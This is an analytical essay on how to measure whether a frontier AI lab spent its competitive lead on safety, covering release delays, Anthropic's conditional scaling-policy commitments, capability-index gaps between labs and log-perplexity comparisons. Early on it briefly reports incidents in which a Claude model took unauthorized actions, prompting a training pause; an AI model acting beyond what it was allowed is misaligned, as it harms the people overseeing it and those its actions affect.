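# Measuring whether a frontier AI lab spent its lead on safety

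## What would it mean for a lab to spend its lead on safety?

A frontier AI lab is a company, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, that trains AI models at or near the limit of what anyone can build. When a lab finishes a model that no rival can yet match, it can release the model immediately to win customers. It "spends its lead on safety" if it instead delays the release to test the model, fix the problems it finds and build safeguards, at the risk that a rival catches up in the meantime.

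Labs claim to have spent some of their lead on safety. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company has at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. An outsider cannot check such a claim without first defining what counts as a lead and as spending it.

### The stages of a model's life

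A model usually passes through six stages.

1. In pretraining, the lab trains a neural network to predict a very large body of text and other data. This takes weeks or months and a great deal of computing power.
2. In post-training, the lab trains the network further, on examples, feedback and practice tasks, so that it follows instructions and refuses dangerous requests. Along the way the lab saves versions called checkpoints, and the checkpoint that testers receive may differ from the model that the public gets.
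3. Internal deployment is use of the model by the lab's own staff and systems. Much of that use goes into research on the next model.
4. In external testing, organisations outside the lab, such as METR or the UK AI Security Institute, examine the model for danger. These are external evaluators, and the time they have before release is the testing window.
5. In a limited release, selected partners get access and nobody else does.
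6. In a general release, the public gets access. The lab normally publishes a system card with it, a document on the model's capabilities, tests and safeguards.

The numbered stages can overlap. Staff may start using a checkpoint before post-training ends, and they keep using the model after its release. Some models never get past the fifth stage.

A lab can wait at any of these points, and Anthropic waited at several of them in 2026. It paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, one of which involved unauthorised actions by its model Claude Mythos 5, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quoted Amodei on two more cases. The company paused the general release of new models because its misuse classifiers,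 which screen for dangerous uses, fell short of its standard, and it limited its own use of one model while it tested further and strengthened its monitoring. On 30 November, Amodei disclosed a delay of at least six weeks to the pretraining of the next model, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

Reporters disagreed about when that last delay came. Johnson described six more weeks before the release of the latest model, which would mean the model was already finished. Lotz put the delay before pretraining, when the model would not yet exist. So did Nolan in the text of *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026), although the headline suggests a delay before release.

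### The lead, the delay and the ratio between them

A lab's lead is the time its nearest rival would need to match the lab's best model, counted from the day the lab could have released that model. A capability gap is a difference in test scores, which analysts have to convert into months before they can call it a lead. The conversion is rough even with good data.

The release gap is the time between the end of a model's training and its release. Any company would need some of that time to prepare the servers, write the documentation and set a price. The safety delay is the part that would not have occurred without safety concerns. To calculate it, an analyst needs the counterfactual release date, which is when the lab would have released the model if it had had no safety concerns. The share of the lead spent on safety is the safety delay divided by the lead.

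In an invented example, a lab has a model ready on 1 March and its nearest rival would match it on 1 July, so the lead is 122 days. The lab releases the model on 1 May, a release gap of 61 days. If it would have waited 20 of those days even without safety work, the counterfactual release date is 21 March and the safety delay is 41 days. The lab has spent 41 of its 122 days of lead, or about a third, on safety.

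The answer moves a good deal when one of the invented numbers changes:

| Assumption | Safety delay | Lead | Share of the lead spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 41 days | 122 days | 34% |
| No days would have passed anyway | 61 days | 122 days | 50% |
| 40 days would have passed anyway | 21 days | 122 days | 17% |
| The rival would match the model on 1 June | 41 days | 92 days | 45% |

The 20 days are the hardest of these inputs to estimate. The release date is public and there is some evidence of the rival's progress, but nobody can observe when the lab would have released the model without the safety work. Even people inside the lab may not know the figure if the safety work and the ordinary launch work happened at the same time.

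The idea that a lead gives a developer room for safety predates the current AI race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) formalizes it in a game-theoretic model of teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is also the probability that its AI causes no disaster if that team wins. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. When the teams can see one another's capabilities, the leader can set its safety level at Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1. Δ is the leader's capability advantage over the runner-up, and e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0, a team is as happy for a rival to succeed as to succeed itself, and at e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When e = 1, the leader spends its whole advantage on safety, setting its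 safety level at Δ, because if it spent any more, the runner-up could overtake it by skimping on safety. When e = 0.5, the leader can set its safety level at twice its advantage, because the runner-up would rather see a fairly careful leader win than win recklessly itself.

In that model, the leader can use its advantage only for safety. A real lab can also use it to serve customers, satisfy investors or build its next AI model, so a simple ratio of days becomes misleading.

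### What the ratio leaves out

A lab can put resources into safety without delaying a release. Nolan reported Amodei as saying that Anthropic had in recent months moved dozens of technical staff, mainly from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference, to work indefinitely on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) describes an earlier round, in which about 150 product engineers went to security, reliability and privacy teams and each reassigned team had to meet set security criteria before going back. These moves probably slow the next model, since some of these people were building it, and so they may reduce the lead in a way that a release gap will not show. Figures on computing power would help, and *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development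 inside frontier labs* lists how a lab allocates its compute as one of three things Anthropic proposes to publish.

A lab can also wait without doing any safety work. If it is short of servers for a popular model, or wants a better week for the launch, it can delay the release for two months and call the delay caution. Waiting doesn't always hurt the lab, either. According to Nolan, Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened after the six-week announcement. Other things may have moved the shares that morning, but it is hard to argue that investors saw the wait as ruinous.

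Internal deployment is probably the most serious omission. Suppose that the researchers in the invented example use the finished model from 1 March onwards, and that it helps them complete the next one 41 days sooner. Customers have still waited and the ratio is still a third, but the lab starts the next round in the same position as if it had never waited. Delaying public release reduces a lab's revenue, whereas keeping the model from its own researchers reduces its lead. Anthropic's newest measure delays internal use. Lotz reported that after training each model that "advances the frontier", the company will wait 14 days before using it in research meant to improve the capabilities of future models. An analyst therefore wants two dates for every model, one for public release and one for full internal use, but labs rarely give the second.

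The release gap starts when training ends, so the ratio excludes a six-week delay before pretraining. Amodei plainly thinks such a delay should count. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American frontier companies "are rarely more than a few months apart", which also compares the delay with the lead. If "a few months" means three, six weeks is a little under half the lead. But that figure assumes that training would otherwise have started six weeks earlier, and that the lab did not use the chips and researchers for other capabilities work in the meantime. It seems best to record such a delay separately, with its own start date, rather than include it in a ratio designed for finished models.

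### Anthropic's conditional promise

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, commits the company to delay in some cases when it has a lead. Appendix A of version 3.4, in effect since 8 July 2026, lists commitments that depend on what competitors do. The first applies if Anthropic has developed or will imminently develop a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do so. Anthropic will then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and will delay development and deployment as needed to get that argument, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

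Anthropic makes two further commitments for a closer race. If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall safety posture, and delay until it can. If one competitor adopts a markedly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to do so, but will not necessarily delay.

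In Anthropic's promise, "highly capable" refers to a single threshold, the automation of AI research. A model that is dangerous only because it could help someone make a biological weapon does not trigger the promise. Anthropic will treat the threshold as met in either of two cases. The first is that its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is that AI capabilities are advancing, or Anthropic expects them to advance, at double the pace it would expect without significant help from AI, and double the fastest sustained pace it has seen without such help. This faster progress must also plausibly result from automation and seem likely to accelerate further. Anthropic's definition of doubling makes the second test hard to meet. If the normal yearly gain is ninefold (three times the compute and three times the algorithmic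 efficiency), the doubled rate is 81-fold. In July the company also specified that steady or slowing progress does not count, even if it would have been far slower without AI.

On a plain reading, the first condition was close to met by November 2026, if not already met. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic, in a 10 November filing for its stock-market listing, said it had determined that the threshold was met, based on what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, puts that model below the threshold but calls the assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible, since the filing is about a trend and the system card is about one model. But they leave it unclear whether Appendix A applies, because it covers a highly capable model that exists or is imminent, and the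 filing, as Zinner notes, gives no names or dates for the future models.

Anthropic's promise binds it only if it has "clear evidence" that no competitor will "soon" have such a model, and it defines neither term. Labs keep their strongest unreleased models to themselves, so Anthropic usually won't know what its rivals have, and under this wording that ignorance releases it from the promise. The company concedes in the appendix that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies and will have to use its judgment. If Amodei is right that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, the condition will seldom be met, and it will fail in close races, where the temptation to skimp on safety is strongest.

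The duty is also easier to end than to trigger. It begins only if there is clear evidence, but it ends once Anthropic no longer *believes* that its lead is significant. The company doesn't say how many days count as "significant", though that number would determine how much of a lead it has promised to spend. In the invented example, suppose that the lab makes no progress while it waits and regards any lead above 60 days as significant. It could stop waiting after 62 of its 122 days, having spent about half its lead. If the threshold were 90 days, it could stop after 32, having spent about a quarter.

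Anthropic decides all of this itself, including whether a model is highly capable. The chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer have the final say on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on the plans that follow from it. Outside reviewers comment on some of the company's risk reports, and a separate yearly third-party review checks whether the company followed its procedures, but not whether it decided well. It matters who judges when a model is close to the threshold, and outsiders have already come to a somewhat different view from Anthropic's. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic had put the acceleration below a factor of 2. METR calculated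 1.97 from the company's private figures, according to Zinner, who adds that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards the threshold not having been crossed by then.

### The argument over making it conditional

Anthropic previously appeared to promise more. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) opens by describing the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. That sentence does not mention rivals. When the company rewrote the policy in February 2026, it cited a collective-action problem. It argued that catastrophic risk depends on what all developers do, and that if a careful developer stops while others carry on, those with the weakest protections set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. An executive told TIME that it made no sense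 to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", a remark repeated in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

A second reason is that the old rules gave Anthropic a motive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it could oblige the company to adopt very costly protections or even to pause. Williams and Freund set out this argument in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, and largely accept the company's case. They also point out that the earlier promise was softer than many people believed. The first version let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", and the second let it lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. On their reading, Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards that it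 could relax if rivals were lax, but since the 2026 change it starts from weaker ones and adds to them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

Critics answer that the starting point is what mattered. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains that the company is no longer committed to holding back a potentially unsafe model if someone else has released one first. Williams and Freund, though sympathetic, think the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, because breaking an explicit promise to pause would have brought public scrutiny and perhaps regulators. They argue that a risk report in which the company admits to high risk and proceeds anyway will not have that effect. They also worry that other companies will take the change as permission to weaken their own promises. If the problem really is collective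 action, they add, Anthropic should press harder for regulation.

The deeper disagreement is over what happens when one lab pauses alone. Anthropic reasons that a lone pause would mainly help less careful rivals. *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities* argues that this ignores many of the effects such a pause could have. One, named by Williams and Freund, is that a company that gives up money to pause shows that it takes the danger seriously, which might move others to act. Nobody has tested a lone pause at any length. The benefit to rivals is easier to predict than the influence on others, which may be why Anthropic gives it more weight, but that influence could still be large.

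Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it likes, as Anthropic (2026) clarified in April, and the company writes in Appendix A that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix does not cover. It needed no other authority for its 2026 delays. But a freedom to pause is not a commitment that outsiders can hold the company to, and its commercial interests favor continuing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the company's prospectus in October as a plan built on AI that improves AI, with a warning that the business will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. The same capability is supposed to trigger the company's promise to wait. Mowshowitz also concluded that Anthropic would not slow down unilaterally, apart from taking in outside evaluators. That conclusion was too strong, because a month later the company announced its six-week delay and its 14-day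 wait, both of them unilateral. The 14-day wait is still much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei has proposed as a rule for the whole industry.

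## How far ahead is a lab, and how can outsiders tell?

Judging Anthropic's 14-day wait, or its promise to delay while it is clearly ahead, requires some estimate of how far ahead it is, because two weeks is about half of a one-month lead but a small fraction of a one-year lead. Outsiders can use test scores to estimate the lead for released models. They had almost nothing to go on for unreleased models until November 2026, when OpenAI published a measurement that labs can make as soon as pretraining ends.

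### One scale for many tests

A benchmark is a standard set of questions or tasks, and it can distinguish between models only while their scores differ. Strong models now get nearly full marks on tests that were hard two years ago, so no single benchmark can track the frontier for long. The research group Epoch AI therefore combines the results of many benchmarks into one number per model, called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

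Epoch gives each model a capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a steepness, a. It then assumes that the model's score on the benchmark will be close to

1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

A model whose capability C equals the benchmark's difficulty D scores 50%. If a is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 73% and a model two units above scores 88%. Software fits C, D and a to all the known scores at once. Two models can be compared even if they haven't taken the same tests, as long as other models link them. For example, a 2023 model and a 2026 model can each share benchmarks with a 2024 model.

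Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150, so a point means only a twentieth of the distance between those two models. Going from 155 to 160 may not take the same increase in ability as going from 135 to 140.

The scores are also uncertain. Epoch estimates the error by refitting the index hundreds of times, each time on benchmark results drawn at random, with repeats, from its collection. For the best models of mid-2026, the 90% interval is about six points wide. Scores also shift as new results come in. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.35 in the data behind Epoch's comparison of open and closed models in the first five months of 2026, and 161.71 in the data of 1 September.

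### From points to months

The simplest way to convert a gap in index points into time is to divide it by the number of points the top score rises each year. Epoch AI fitted a straight line through the models that topped the index when they came out. That line has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The line for non-reasoning models rose by 6 points a year. At 14 points a year, a seven-point gap is six months.

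The other method is to match dates. An analyst takes the follower's current score and finds when the leader first passed it. If that happened in November and it is now April, the follower is five months behind. This method doesn't require fitting a trend, and because it uses only the order of the scores, it works even if a point represents a bigger improvement in one part of the scale than in another. But the frontier moves in jumps, a few releases at a time, so the estimate depends on when the jumps happen.

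Epoch's comparison of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, with closed models shows how much the methods' results can differ. Epoch compared them for each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. The gap averaged 8 points (90% interval 7 to 11), but the lag averaged only four months.

| Method | Lead of closed models over open ones |
|---|---|
| 8 points at 14 points a year | 6.9 months |
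| 7 to 11 points at 14 points a year | 6.0 to 9.4 months |
| Matching dates, lenient rule | 4 months |
| Matching dates, strict rule | 6 months |

Most of the difference comes from the rule for deciding when the follower has caught up. Epoch's main, lenient rule counts an open model as having caught up with an older closed one if it scores higher in at least 5% of the refitted indexes, which means the closed model is no longer *significantly* better. This sensibly avoids declaring a gap where there may be none, but it counts every uncertain case in the follower's favor. The stricter rule requires the open model to have the higher central score, and the lag then grows to six months.

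For example, on 20 April 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that scored 151.60. No closed model had scored that high until Google released Gemini 3 Pro, at 153.45, on 18 November 2025. Under the strict rule, Kimi was five months behind. But the two models' intervals overlap heavily. If Kimi beat Gemini in at least 5% of the refits, it counts as level with Gemini under the lenient rule. Gemini led until OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, so in that case the lag would be a little over four months.

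Three days after Kimi came out, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro. This widened the gap from 6.1 points to 7.8, or from 5.3 months to 6.6 at 14 points a year, while the date-matched lag grew by only three days. Averaging over several months smooths out some of this jump, but the two averages can still differ.

The strict rule gives about six months and the trend gives about seven, and Epoch's description of its method does not fully explain the difference. The choice of trend could explain it. The trend of 14 points a year comes from data that Epoch took in September, after many scores had changed, whereas the 8-point gap comes from the spring. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives Epoch's frontier trend as 16.6 points a year. It isn't clear why the two figures differ, but at 16.6 points a year the 8-point gap is 5.8 months, about the same as the strict rule's six.

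An analyst should divide the gap by the follower's pace, because the lead depends on how soon the *follower* catches up. The frontier's pace is only a stand-in. Using Epoch's method, Ivanov estimates the pace of the best open-weight reasoning models at 13.3 points a year, which gives a lead of 7.2 months.

Epoch thinks its estimate of the lag may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, plausibly because their makers tune them harder to the public tests. The leading closed labs also do not always release their best models. Epoch had earlier found an average lag of three months from January 2023 to October 2025.

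### The distance between individual labs

Anthropic and OpenAI have more important rivals than open models as a group. Anyone can use Epoch's published scores to calculate the distance between labs, and the table below gives those distances for models released by 13 August 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June, leads with a score of 162.48. The last column shows the time from the day the frontier first passed each lab's score to 13 August.

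| Lab | Best model | ECI | Gap in points | Months at 14 points a year | Months by matching dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.71 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 2.1 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | 157.33 | 5.2 | 4.4 | 5.3 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157.12 | 5.4 | 4.6 | 5.3 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.42 | 6.1 | 5.2 | 5.3 |
| xAI | Grok 4.6 | 156.15 | 6.3 | 5.4 | 6.2 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | 155.18 | 7.3 | 6.3 | 6.2 |
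| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | 155.16 | 7.3 | 6.3 | 6.2 |

Anthropic and OpenAI were effectively level. Their models' 90% intervals overlap almost entirely (159.3 to 165.8 for Fable 5, 159.0 to 164.9 for GPT-5.5 Pro), so OpenAI may well have had the better model. Everyone else was four to six months behind. The list probably understates Google's position, since Google's best entry is from its smaller and cheaper Flash line and Epoch lists no larger Google model after Gemini 3.1 Pro in February. The list also stops before GPT-6, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4, and a single release can change the order when two labs are this close.

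The same data show how long leads have lasted. The next table lists seven models that topped the index and the time until another lab released a model that scored at least as high.

| Model | Released | First match by another lab | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 (OpenAI) | 17 December 2024 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 104 |
| o3 (OpenAI) | 16 April 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 216 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 7 August 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 103 |
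| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 18 November 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 23 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI) | 11 December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 126 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 23 April 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 47 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 9 June 2026 | None by 13 August | 65 or more |

These figures broadly support Amodei's remark that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, but the individual rows are less reliable. The longest lead in the table is o3's, at 216 days. However, xAI's Grok 4 scored only 0.15 points below o3 after 84 days, a gap far inside the margin of error. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.09 points below GPT-5.2 Pro after 56 days. If either model had scored slightly higher, the corresponding lead would have been less than half as long.

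All of these counts start on the day of release, but a lead should start on the day the lab *could* have released the model, so they understate the lead of a lab that holds its model back. In the invented example, the lead is 122 days, but an outsider counting between releases would get 61. The safety delay of 41 days then looks like two thirds of the lead instead of one third. A lab that holds a model back long enough will seem to have had no lead at all. The rival's own delays make the lead look longer, since a rival that had a matching model ready on 1 June and held it back for a month will seem slower than it was.

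### Why an old gap is a poor guide to the present one

A lab's lead is the time the follower will take to reach the leader's current level. Date matching instead measures how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. The two are equal if both labs improve at the same steady pace, and differ otherwise. Suppose the leader scores 160 and passed the follower's current score of 155 four months ago. The follower will reach 160 in three months if it gains 20 points a year, or in six months if it gains 10. Knowing when the leader passed 155 does little to predict which of these will happen.

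Labs do change pace, and at different times. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a comment thread that has continued into the autumn of 2026, breaks the index down by lab. In this account, the acceleration of 2024 was mostly OpenAI's. Its slope roughly doubled when it introduced reasoning models, and for a while OpenAI more or less was the frontier. Anthropic's slope doubled only in late 2025. It had been slightly steeper than OpenAI's before either doubled and was slightly steeper again once both had, which let Anthropic catch up. The data are sparse and noisy, as nostalgebraist acknowledges, but if the account is right, the common trend of 14 points a year is a blend that may describe neither lab well, and an OpenAI lead over Anthropic would have looked more secure in early 2026 than it was.

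The choice of rate matters even for very small gaps. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) discussed a METR graph that plots unreleased Anthropic models alongside public ones on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the index. Two of the unreleased models had the same dates as public models, and their scores differed by 1.6 to 1.7 points. dprkay took each pair to be different checkpoints of the same underlying model and converted the gap to three weeks, using the graph's trend of 29 points a year. At 14 points a year, the gap would be six weeks.

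A past average also has the weakness of including only gaps that have closed. A lead that is still running, like Fable 5's in August, has no final length. Leaving it out biases the average towards short leads, and so does counting it as 65 days.

### Leads differ by skill

An index averages over skills, so it can hide that a lab is far ahead in one and behind in another. Skills also improve at different rates, so the same gap can be worth a different number of months for each. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up on three of four capability measures around the time reasoning models arrived. The exception was an index made from WeirdML V2, a set of machine-learning problems that allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. A single straight line fitted those results best, which indicates steady progress. Epoch suggests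 this is because recent reinforcement learning, in which models learn by practising tasks and getting feedback, has not concentrated on working under such tight limits.

For a safety question, the relevant skill is usually a specific one, such as finding software vulnerabilities or doing AI research. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's index of AI research capabilities, the MCI. The paper's full title includes the claim that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. An outsider asking whether Anthropic had time to make a hacking-capable model safer should look for its lead in hacking, but may find that only the general index covers enough models. In that case, it seems better to use the general figure and label it as general than to present it as a measure of hacking.

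### How a release shortens the lead

Releasing a model to customers also gives rivals access to it. Rivals can train their own models on its answers, which is called distillation, and can learn from its abilities which lines of research are paying off. Some of their catching up after a release is therefore due to the release itself, but it is hard to say how much. Nearly all the models in the index are public, so there is no comparison group of similar models that labs kept private and rivals matched without this help.

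Labs behave as if this kind of information has value. When METR assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic said the redactions were aimed at confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". However, the redacted material was internal evidence rather than a product, and a company can have other motives for secrecy.

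If releases help rivals, waiting to release lengthens the lead. In the invented example, suppose the rival would match the model on 1 July if the lab released it on 1 March, but not until 1 August if the lab waited until 1 May. Waiting would lengthen the lead from 122 days to 153, so a safety delay of 41 days would take up 27% of it instead of 34%. The lab would lose two months of sales and gain one month of lead. A limited release would presumably help the rival less than a public release but more than waiting, since the lab can watch chosen partners more closely than the public.

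This means waiting hurts a lab less than it seems to, at least in the race. It also means an analyst has no single lead to divide by and has to choose between the lead the lab would have had if it had released its model immediately and the lead it actually had. The first is closer to what the lab could have known when it decided.

### Measuring models that nobody outside has tested

All of this depends on test scores, which outsiders can collect only for models they are allowed to use. Log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss, could fill part of the gap. It measures how well a base model (the network after pretraining and before post-training) predicts text it has not seen.

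Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it gave to "chocolate" as the next token (a word or piece of a word). The tester does this for every token in the text, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability and averages the results. Lower scores are better. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would score 0, and one that gave each a probability of 0.5 would score 0.69.

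On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed that developers use log-perplexity to compare models and to set shared safety limits. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a very large body of data, and that other methods mainly harness it. He also published OpenAI's figures, while conceding that this gives competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands. The figures listed in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) include about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. A score of 0.99 corresponds to a typical probability of 37% for the correct token, and 0.76 to 47%.

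Two days later METR published *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis of the 13 models. It fits two straight lines to the scores, leaving out one internal model. In the first, log-perplexity falls by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026. In the second, which starts in February 2026, it falls by about 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast.

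This makes it hard to convert a gap into time. Suppose a lab has an unreleased model 0.02 better than its rival's. At the old pace, the rival needs 0.02 / 0.022 years, or about 11 months, to catch up. At the new pace, it needs 0.02 / 0.156 years, or about a month and a half. A six-week delay would use up roughly an eighth of the lead at the old pace and nearly all of it at the new one. The two paces differ by a factor of seven, far more than the disputed ECI trends of 14 and 16.6 points a year.

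People disagree about why the line bent, and the reason determines which pace applies. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from around March 2026 in much the same terms. If so, the steep stretch is mostly a one-off recovery, and a rival that never had the problem would not show it. This explanation fits the timing well, though gw does not claim to know that it is right, only that it is the one other explanations have to improve on.

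The bend could also come partly from how OpenAI took the measurements. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but accepts that it is possible, noting that OpenAI admits to having little held-out data. He thinks the graph shows hardly any progress in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and then a large improvement from GPT-5.3 on.

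### Why the published curves cannot yet rank labs

OpenAI tested its models on its own private code. Other labs have no access to that code, and scores on different texts can't be compared because some text is easier to predict. Anthropic published its own curve on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). According to *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026), that curve also comes from the company's own code. Readers can therefore compare the slopes of the two curves to see which lab is improving faster, but they can't compare the heights to see how far ahead one lab is.

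Scores might not be comparable even on identical text, because labs divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, and the negative logarithms total 100 for each. If one lab divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 80 longer ones, the first lab's model scores 1.0 and the second's scores 1.25, which looks worse. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI's own curve may not correct for a change in how text is divided between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

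There is also the matter of what log-perplexity leaves out. It describes the base model, and much of what users get comes from the reinforcement learning that follows. Kaplan's post contains some striking examples, which oaoage tabulates using the AECI:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

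Models with similar loss can differ widely in capability. GPT-4o and o3 differ by 0.002 in loss, which is about a month of progress at the old pace, but by 18 points on Epoch's index, which is well over a year at 14 points a year. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower on the index. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss and scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan adds that a lab can change its loss by altering its training set-up or the format of the test, and that a cap on loss would push development towards reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous.

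Ivanov tried to measure how much progress log-perplexity misses, using 19 open-weight reasoning models from January 2025 to July 2026. He tested all their base models on the same recent text, corrected for differences in tokens, and fitted ECI as a linear function of log-perplexity and release date. At a fixed log-perplexity, ECI rose by 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0), about half the pace of the open-weight frontier. The result was similar for code, web pages and a mixture. Ivanov notes that it is unknown whether closed labs follow the same pattern. If they do, two labs with equal log-perplexity could still be months apart.

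Conversely, the trend in OpenAI's log-perplexity changes slope in 2026, but the trends in the broader indexes do not. In a note on 5 December, METR hypothesised that this is because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, so a better base model need not raise scores at the same rate (Techkoll, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026). METR says the note was reviewed less thoroughly than its usual reports.

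The charts also don't show when each model finished training. METR plotted the models by release date, and OpenAI's chart, as Raschka describes it, uses the date of release or evaluation. A base model may have existed for months before the public saw anything made from it, and anyone measuring a safety delay needs to know about those months. If OpenAI began to release its models sooner after training in 2026, that alone would make the curve steeper. If it began to wait longer, the models improved faster than the curve shows. An outsider therefore can't tell from the curve whether a model came out late because training finished late or because the lab waited to release it.

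Labs could fix most of this with fairly little effort. They could run their base models on the same text, which none of the models has trained on, and divide the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens. They could then report the result with the date pretraining ended. Outsiders could match dates as Epoch does with ECI, but they could count from the end of pretraining and include unreleased models. Ivanov's work suggests that the technical problems are manageable, though it was possible only because anyone can download the models he used. For closed models, labs would have to run the test themselves or give a trusted evaluator access.

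The numbers should still be paired with a capability index that captures what reinforcement learning adds. Kaplan proposes combining several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic intends to share data with OpenAI and others. On 30 November, Mowshowitz called on Anthropic to publish its curve, and it did so within the week, so reluctance to share may have weakened.

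### Reporting a lead as a range

With evidence like this, a single number of months is misleading. Readers also need to know which two models are being compared, the date, the measure, and the range that reasonable alternatives produce. For open and closed models in early 2026, the lenient date matching gives four months and the top of Epoch's interval gives a little over nine, so "four to nine months, probably six or seven" is about right. Epoch thinks its method tends to underestimate the gap.

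When comparing two individual labs, error in the scores is the largest source of uncertainty. In August 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was 0.8 points ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro. If the errors in the two scores were independent, the 90% range for the difference would be about −3.7 to 5.1 points. With scores rising 14 points a year, that means Anthropic could be anywhere from three months behind to four months ahead. The real range is probably narrower, because many of the same benchmarks feed both scores and so their errors aren't independent, but it would almost certainly still include zero. The same calculation for Gemini 3.7 Flash gives Anthropic a lead over Google of one to eight months.

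It is better to state errors with a known direction separately than to widen the range to cover them. Counting from release dates understates the lead of a lab that held its model back. Counting only public models overstates the lead if the rival has a better one in-house. OpenAI did in November, when its chart included an internal model with a lower log-perplexity than GPT-6.2's.

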